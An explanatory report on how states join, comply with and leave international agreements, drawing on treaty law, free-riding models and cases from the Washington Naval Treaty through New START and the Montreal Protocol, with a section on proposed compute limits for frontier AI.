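# Participation and withdrawal in international climate and technology agreements

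## What joining, obeying and leaving an agreement involve

States use international agreements to address problems that none can solve alone, such as the thinning of the ozone layer or the spread of nuclear weapons. Many of these agreements require each member to give something up (a cheap refrigerant, some coal-fired power, a class of battleship) for a benefit that every state enjoys. Membership varies widely. Every state belongs to the ozone treaty, but the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Since 2023 researchers have drafted similar agreements for artificial intelligence, and most of the evidence on whether the major powers would join one and stay in it comes from the older treaties.

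Participation means which states are parties to an agreement and what share of the problem they account for. Compliance means whether those parties do what the agreement requires. Depth means how much their behavior differs from what it would have been without the agreement.

### How a state becomes bound

Delegations negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it, but adoption does not bind their states to the treaty. Signing it commits a state to little. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, treat a signature as a signal of intent and note that domestic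 political obstacles may keep a state from ever going further.

A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally declaring its consent after getting any approval its constitution requires. A state that missed the signing can usually accede instead, with the same effect. Once the treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it becomes a party, meaning that the treaty legally binds it.

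Most treaties set a threshold for entry into force, so that the first states to ratify do not take on its obligations while others are still deciding. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer lists two kinds of threshold, a minimum number of ratifications and ratification by particular states. The second kind gives each named state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, has never entered into force because several of the countries on its list have not ratified it. Thresholds also do little to persuade reluctant states. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) notes that Kyoto's emission limits became binding only after a substantial number of countries had ratified, and judges that this condition did little to change anyone's behavior.

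Domestic approval can determine whether a country joins an agreement. In the United States, the Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. With all 100 voting, 34 can block it, and no party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so in practice a treaty needs support from both parties. President Clinton signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but when the Senate voted in 1999, it received 48 of the 67 votes it needed.

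A president can also join some agreements alone, where existing law and the president's own powers are enough to carry them out. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without a Senate vote. A later president can leave the same way, as Donald Trump did. But Senate approval restricts joining much more than leaving. The Constitution has no rule on who may end a treaty, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew the country from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it thirty years before.

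### Free riding

Domestic politics is only part of why states hold back. They can also free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of other states' restraint without sharing the cost. Suppose two countries share a lake and both dump waste in it. Either country could treat its own waste for $3 billion a year, which would make the water cleaner and bring each country a benefit worth $2 billion a year. If both treat their waste, each pays $3 billion and gets $4 billion in benefits, so both come out $1 billion ahead. But whatever its neighbor does, a country that treats its own waste pays $3 billion and gets only $2 billion in benefits from doing so. Each country does best if its neighbor pays while it does nothing. So neither treats its waste, and both forgo the $1 billion gain.

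Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A chapter on environmental treaties from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses the same kind of game to show the effect of a penalty. In the lake example, a $2 billion fine for dumping would make treatment the better choice for both countries, whatever the other did. Two firms in the same country could write that fine into a contract and a court would enforce it, but no third party has that power between countries. According to the FAO chapter, an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender appear, or accept the punishment if it loses. An international agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer keeping it to leaving it.

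The lake example is harsher than real life in one respect, because the two governments choose only once. Real states can respond the following year to a neighbor's dumping, or form a coalition that cuts pollution more as it grows. In most economic models, however, such coalitions help little when many countries share the problem.

Experience with voluntary promises fits the bleak version fairly well. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet that target individually. Barrett reports that none of them did, and that global emissions had risen 32 percent by 2004. He attributes the failures to the lake problem, in which a country that cuts alone bears the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit. Four missed pledges cannot prove that motive, since governments also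 break promises that would have benefited them, but they do show that the pledges did little to secure cuts when no other country's action depended on them.

A second drawback of acting alone is leakage. If some countries restrict a polluting industry, production tends to move to countries that don't, and emissions there go up. A country that stays out can therefore gain both cleaner air and factories.

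### Barrett's three requirements

Barrett reduces the design problem to three demands. A treaty must attract broad participation. It must give its parties a reason to comply. And it must do both while requiring a substantial change, which in the climate case means large cuts in global emissions. An agreement can manage any two of these and still fail:

- **Without participation**, a few committed states cut deeply and keep their word while everyone else carries on, which is the danger when a country the size of the United States stays out, as it did from Kyoto.
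- **Without compliance**, states accept demanding targets and then miss them, as Canada was doing in 2005, when its emissions stood 30 percent above its Kyoto target.
- **Without depth**, everyone joins and everyone complies because there is nothing much to do. By 2008 only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia were outside the UN's 1992 climate convention, which requires no cuts.

Only the convention clearly meets exactly two of the three demands. Barrett concludes that Kyoto met none, since global emissions would have kept rising even with full participation and perfect compliance.

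The demands also conflict. After the United States refused Kyoto, Canada and Japan made ratification conditional on more generous counting of the carbon their forests absorb. This concession increased participation but reduced the agreement's depth. According to Helfer, drafters who want a deep agreement can limit it to a small group of like-minded states, or they can widen it with inducements: side payments (money or technology that makes joining worthwhile), technical help, or provisions that let a state adjust or drop its commitments later.

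An agreement can meet all three demands, as Barrett's example from trade shows. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panel and appeals body both ruled against the tariffs, but the United States kept them. WTO rules then allowed the EU to retaliate, and it drew up a list of American goods to tax, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. In December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to start, President Bush lifted the American ones, though no court had compelled him to. The threat was believable because the EU had good reason to carry it out. The United States never considered quitting the WTO, because members could then have denied it the low tariffs that membership brings.

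This is difficult to apply to climate treaties, whose parties cannot withhold a stable climate from anyone in the way that WTO members can withhold market access from a state that leaves. They have to find some other benefit to deny, or a penalty such as a tariff on outsiders. Even in the steel case, as Barrett concedes, the United States broke the rules first, probably because retaliation takes so long.

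### The law of leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party that shows either must give twelve months' notice.

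Which treaties are of that nature is disputed. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, recounts that Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the Convention, wanted to list trade treaties and alliances as agreements that a state could leave, and disarmament treaties as agreements that would continue indefinitely. His colleagues could not agree on the lists, so they compromised on the vague wording of Article 56. If a new arms-control or technology treaty had no exit clause, its parties would therefore argue over whether any of them could leave.

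North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that withdrawal was impossible. The UN Secretary-General, relying on Article 54, said that North Korea could leave only if every other party consented, and Denmark said that it did not. By 2000 North Korea was submitting its overdue reports again. The outcome upheld the law, but this was an easy case because the covenant did little to constrain North Korea in practice.

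Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and its drafters deliberately made it hard to use. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform.

A treaty's exit clause, if it has one, usually sets a notice period, the time between a party's announcement that it is leaving and the end of its obligations. The leaving state remains bound by the treaty during this period, and it stays responsible for any breach it commits then, even after it has left. Helfer argues that this discourages states from withdrawing and immediately doing what the treaty forbids. The notice period also gives the other parties time to respond or bargain, and the leaving state can revoke its notice at any point before it takes effect. Some treaties also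 bar parties from giving notice for an initial period. The Kyoto Protocol barred it for three years and then required one year's notice.

Few withdrawal clauses require a state to give a reason for leaving. Arms-control treaties are the main exception, but they generally let the departing state judge whether its reason is good enough.

The argument for including an exit clause in a treaty is that a government unsure how the treaty will turn out is more willing to join, and to accept deeper commitments, if it can leave lawfully. The argument against is that states that may leave at any moment are poor partners to invest with. Helfer sees no general solution, only a balance between making exit so easy that states leave when compliance becomes inconvenient and making it so hard that they refuse to join, or stay and cheat.

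Exits are uncommon. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004 and found that at least one party had left 191 of them, or 3.5 percent. But the count mixes demanding treaties with ones that require almost nothing of their members, so it is weak evidence of how often parties leave the demanding ones.

### How much notice treaties require

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined exit clauses in a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. Helfer reports that 60 percent of the agreements had such a clause, and that the notice required was most often twelve months or six. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. These figures are only a rough guide to agreements among many states, because most of the sample were treaties between two states, which end when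 either one leaves. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, gives a share of 70 percent for a later sample.

According to Peacock and colleagues, Koremenos and Nau studied 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found longer notice periods where the parties had more reason to defect. This fits the free-riding argument, because long notice reduces the gain from a sudden exit.

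Environmental treaties taken as a whole look less calculated. Peacock and colleagues coded 619 of them, all signed between 1994 and 2014:

| Notice required before leaving | Share of treaties |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 12 months | just over 25% |
| Exactly 12 months | about 34% |
| More than 12 months | about 2% |
| No notice period given | about 36% |

Their statistical model suggests that states are more likely to sign a treaty with a long notice period, but only about a dozen of the 619 treaties (2 percent) have one, which is a small sample. They also found that a state is more likely to sign a treaty whose notice period matches those it has accepted before. If so, twelve-month notice may be popular as much because of habit as because of strategy.

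### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Training compute is the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Proposals for a binding limit most often cap training compute because it is a single number that outsiders might be able to check, as the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips in very large data centers.

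A limit on what AI systems can do would address the danger more directly than a compute ceiling, but it is harder to write. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that nobody has a definition of capability levels that would hold up against a developer trying to get around it, and that states would disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. A compute ceiling is also easy to relax, since the parties need only raise the number, but better algorithms and data continue to improve AI systems under the ceiling.

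Withdrawal is a particular problem for such a limit. Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That seems doubtful, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI limit would foresee that one. The agreement would therefore need its own exit clause. Finke proposes four months' notice so that members would be free to respond before an outsider catches up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. Four months is short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed. The proposal also reverses the usual reasoning about free riding, in which long notice protects members from one another. If the leading AI developer withdrew, the other members would have only four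 months' warning.

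## Limits on warships and nuclear weapons, 1922 to 2026

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all had large fleets of battleships planned or under construction. In February 1922 they joined France and Italy in signing the Washington Naval Treaty, an early and unusually precise attempt by rival powers to cap a weapon. Its main limits applied to capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from the series Foreign Relations of the United States, sets these totals:

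| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals put the American, British and Japanese navies in a ratio of 5:5:3. To reach this ratio, the three countries had to scrap ships they had already built or started. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and apart from a few listed exceptions, no party could start one for ten years.

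Japan accepted the smaller share for strategic reasons. Its naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the United States would be less of a threat in the Pacific if it had to shrink its fleet, as the National WWII Museum explains in *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Under Article XIX, the United States and Britain also agreed not to build new bases or strengthen old ones in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without new or stronger bases there, an American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan.

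Smaller warships had no overall cap, so the navies competed in cruisers instead, building many of them to the limit of 10,000 tons per ship. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan capped cruisers too. Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps' copy) also extended the pause in replacing capital ships through 1936.

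The Washington treaty had unusual exit terms. It would last at least until the end of 1936, and any of the five parties could end it for all of them, then or later, by giving two years' notice. A state that left therefore could not free ride on the others' restraint.

Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. This was less than 13 years after the treaty was signed, not at the end of a 24-year period as Finke says, and the treaty expired less than 15 years after signing. Ambassador Hiroshi Saito explained in his note *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all had refused. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) answered in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with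 different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets.

The notice period left two years for negotiation, but neither side changed its position. On January 15, 1936, Japan walked out of a second naval conference in London. Its spokesman blamed the other powers for refusing a common upper limit for every navy, according to the Press Association's report *Japan Withdraws*. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that American and British leaders took the news calmly because they expected to win any arms race that followed.

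Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty that would limit battleship guns to 14 inches if Japan agreed. An escalator clause let them exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it did. A telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that in 1937 Britain prepared to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch limit and to do nothing that would trigger the clause. Japan refused. That November it began building the battleship *Yamato*, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, and in 1938 the three treaty powers raised their battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

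### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and the assurance that their neighbors have made the same promise.

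The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade all others from having them, and Pakistan would not join while India stayed out. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, while Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Only a few countries stayed out, but they were among those that most wanted nuclear weapons, so the number of parties makes participation look better than it is.

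Under Article X, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had put a similar clause in their 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and it became standard in nuclear agreements. A party leaving the NPT must explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council three months in advance. (Finke gives the notice as six months.)

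North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea cited that demand and American military exercises with South Korea as its reasons. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. The notice was a fairly successful bargaining move, since in 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium program.

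The 1994 deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It claimed it needed only one more day of notice because it had used up the rest in 1993. Many parties do not accept that it ever left, and the United States still treats it as in breach of the treaty. The dispute did little to restrain North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. According to Finke's survey, published in mid-2026, no other party has used Article X.

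### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It restricted defenses against long-range missiles, and from 1974 it allowed each side only one site with up to 100 interceptors. The reasoning was that a country with a good missile shield might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful arms treaties serve several purposes at once, and that different supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage.

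President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001. He argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states, and that relations with Russia had changed since the Cold War. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to cut each side's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. In June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it would no longer observe START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had not yet entered into force.

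Building a new weapon can take more than a decade, so a rival's behavior in the first year or two is weak evidence of its eventual response. Many observers concluded from Russia's mild initial response to the ABM withdrawal that leaving had done little harm. In 2018, however, Putin presented a set of new weapons meant to get past American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said that Russia had developed them because of the withdrawal, though he may have been using it to justify weapons that Russia wanted anyway.

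### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and claimed that American missile-defense launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles.

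In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, saying that Russia had violated it. President Trump had also complained that the treaty restricted the United States while China, which was never a party, built the banned missiles without limit. Russia immediately suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on August 2, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a range the treaty had banned. Russia offered not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had none, but NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In August 2025 Russia ended its moratorium on deploying the missiles.

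### The expiry of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Either party could have withdrawn with three months' notice, but neither did. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired on February 5, 2026.

By then New START had been working badly for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Russia said it would still keep to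 the numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding data and barring Russian inspectors.

Before New START expired, Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer. *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on the day the treaty ended, Trump called it badly negotiated and claimed in a post that it was "being grossly violated". He wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads. China refuses to join such talks, arguing that its arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

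Russia did not immediately announce a build-up. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on February 11 that it was still keeping to the main limits for now, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. But without inspections or data exchanges, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to check this. In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement had still not begun, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They set no weapons limits in reaffirming that nobody can win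 a nuclear war, a principle Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had stated in 1985.

In all three cases, American leaders complained about countries outside the treaty, namely "rogue" states in 2001 and China in 2019 and 2026. A treaty between two rivals becomes less attractive to them as a third country catches up, even if both comply.

### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list was meant to cover every country that might be able to build a bomb.

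The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. More than 170 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are not among them. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. Each of the nine is under less pressure to ratify because its government can say that ratifying would achieve nothing while others hold out.

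The NPT's drafters chose a lower threshold. The treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, so it could enter into force in 1970 without France and China, which both joined in 1992. If it had required ratification by a list of states that included India, as the test ban does, it might still not be in force.

Even so, nuclear testing almost stopped. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested in the 25 years after that. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced, since the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing before they signed it. The treaty organization runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect explosions, but the treaty's rules for on-site inspection apply only after it enters into force. When an American diplomat accused China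 of secret nuclear tests in February 2026, the United States could not demand an inspection under the treaty.

### Five neighbors leave the landmine convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland announced similar plans two weeks later. All five border Russia, and all said they were leaving because the Russian military threat had grown since the invasion of Ukraine. The Baltic states submitted their notices in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so all five were out by late February 2026.

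The five countries that left were not free riding, because they had given up a weapon that Russia had kept and was using on a large scale in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention, so the threat did not force every neighbor to leave.

The convention's exit clause may have hastened the departures. A state that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold during wars, when armies most want to use mines, but the rule also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early. Ukraine, already at war, had missed the chance to do so. In July 2025 it declared it was suspending the convention's operation, a step the convention does not provide for.

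### Why arms control is rare

Most weapons have never come under any treaty, even though rivals that arm against each other often end up with much the same balance of power as before and a large bill. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states could remove that fear by letting their rivals inspect everything, but refuse because inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

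In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon, and its rival can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. A deal saves both of them money, and the rival can use some of the savings to reward the other for not arming. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, spying alone can support a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if the deal simply collapsed, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The cheater forfeits its reward whether the weapon succeeds and becomes known or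 the rival detects the program first.

Suppose that λ is 10 percent, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon would bring a gain of 50, a deal is possible as long as the rival has at least a one in three chance of detecting the program. If it would bring a gain of 90, that chance has to be at least 78 percent.

Spies and satellites may be good enough to provide that chance of detection. If they are not, the state has to admit inspectors, and the more they see, the better its rival would do in a war. Past a certain point, the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the access needed to catch cheating stays below that point. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because perfect inspection would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no deal. (This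 security cost is missing from the model of an AI pause in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, which counts only the resources that monitoring uses.)

The naval talks fit this explanation well. Battleships took years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so the powers could limit them without inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to check because civilians could quickly become soldiers and airliners could become bombers. Inspection could have solved this, as the Allies had shown when they supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. But Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and its ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany if it saw "the nakedness of the land".

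Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964. The SALT I talks on a similar limit succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to verify a limit on them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants. The two sides reached a deal after American negotiators proposed permanent inspection at a single factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

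Iraq had ended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security agency that protected him. He had good reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

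Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending their theory explains. The INF case also has another explanation: Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks and wanted an agreement. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Better inspection methods helped, but Soviet leaders had also come to care less about the secrets that inspectors might see.

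Russia's suspension of New START is a better recent example. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck a base for Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Putin mentioned such attacks when he explained why American inspectors could not return. He refused the inspections but kept the limits, which is what a state would do if it worried more about what inspectors might learn than about having fewer weapons than its rival.

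Coe and Vaynman's model does not easily explain Japan's departure from the Washington treaty. Battleships were as hard to hide in 1934 as in 1922, so monitoring does not explain why the treaty stopped working after a decade of success. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman attribute the departure to political changes in Japan. Their model could account for it by assuming that Japan's expected gain from arming had risen, but then the explanation would be Japan's changed aims rather than monitoring.

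Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the main obstacle is conflicting aims. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing order while Russia and China want to change it, and countries with opposing goals cannot reach a meaningful agreement. This would explain Japan's exit, since Japan wanted to dominate East Asia and the ratio stood in its way. But it does not easily explain SALT I, which the Soviet Union signed while still trying to spread communism abroad.

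## The ozone treaty and how it came to include every state, 1985 to 2026

Every state is now a party to the ozone treaty and none has ever left, despite the danger of free riding. The suspicions that make arms control rare played little part in the negotiations, because no country gains a military advantage from a thinner ozone layer.

The ozone layer lies in the upper atmosphere and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, could thin it. A thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, and damage to crops. Negotiations began in 1981, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which commits its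 parties to share research and data but does not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. In September 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts.

### What the Protocol required

The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, gases that put out fires. Developed countries had to freeze their use of halons from 1992 and halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The parties tightened the CFC limits twice in the next five years:

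| Meeting | CFC limit for developed countries, compared with 1986 |
| --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | zero from 1996 |

The limits applied to a weighted total, in which each gas counted according to the damage it does. A ton of CFC-115, for example, counted as 0.6 tons of CFC-11. Each country could therefore decide which gases to give up first.

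The Protocol limited both production and consumption of ozone-depleting gases, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If it had limited production alone, a country could have closed its own factories and bought the same gases from a country outside the treaty. Barrett argues that the limit on consumption reduced this leakage and so encouraged states to join.

Parties could tighten the treaty quickly because of an unusual voting rule. Two thirds of the parties voting could lower the limits on gases that the Protocol already covered, provided they accounted for at least half of consumption. These adjustments bound every party, including those that voted against them. Adding a new gas took an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Barrett counts seven rounds of adjustments and amendments by 1998. The Protocol therefore became much stricter after states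 had joined, whereas a treaty that demanded a complete phase-out in 1987 might have attracted fewer of them.

The Protocol was to enter into force at the start of 1989 if at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, and the United States followed in April. Eleven states had ratified by mid-October, but the consumption test was harder to meet because it required most of the large users. On December 16 the European Community and seven of its members ratified together, and the treaty took effect on schedule. The consumption test ensured that the members accounted for most of the problem. Unlike the test-ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 listed states, it gave no single country a veto, because even the United States used less than a third of the world's CFCs.

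### Why the first members joined

Protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country helped. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the cost of carrying out the Protocol at $21 billion and the benefit to Americans at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. The EPA counted benefits far into the 22nd century, so the totals depend heavily on how much weight it gave to deaths in the distant future. But acting alone would still have been worthwhile unless the EPA had overstated the benefit more than sixtyfold.

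On the same figures, cuts by other countries were worth more than $2 trillion to the United States. It therefore had little temptation to free ride and a strong reason to bring other countries into the treaty, even if it had to pay some of them.

The chemical companies' position changed during the negotiations. DuPont, the leading American producer, no longer had patents on CFCs and was making little money from them, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It had researched substitutes and stood to profit if a treaty created a market for them. Barrett notes that the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the substitutes.

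But companies with something to gain did not necessarily want the treaty. In 1986, an American industry group accepted that some international limit on the growth of CFCs was reasonable, but such a limit fell far short of halving CFC use. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the EPA, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the Protocol until the day governments signed it and was "flabbergasted" when they did. Before the signing, he invited companies to a meeting in Montreal to present their alternatives to CFCs, and they disclosed almost nothing. Once they saw that the rules would change, they found more alternatives than they had expected.

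Andersen's account suggests that the treaty made the problem cheaper to solve by pushing companies to look for substitutes. But this is one official's recollection, and the science was changing at the same time. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over populated areas, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. DuPont might have made that decision without the Protocol, but it could hardly have counted on a worldwide market for the substitutes without it.

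### Time, money and the trade ban

Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. They had little reason to pay extra to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. The Protocol let a developing country delay every cut by ten years as long as its annual use stayed below 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. This limit was so generous that India and China, which had about two billion people between them in 1990, could together have used around 600,000 tons a year, more than half of world use in 1986.

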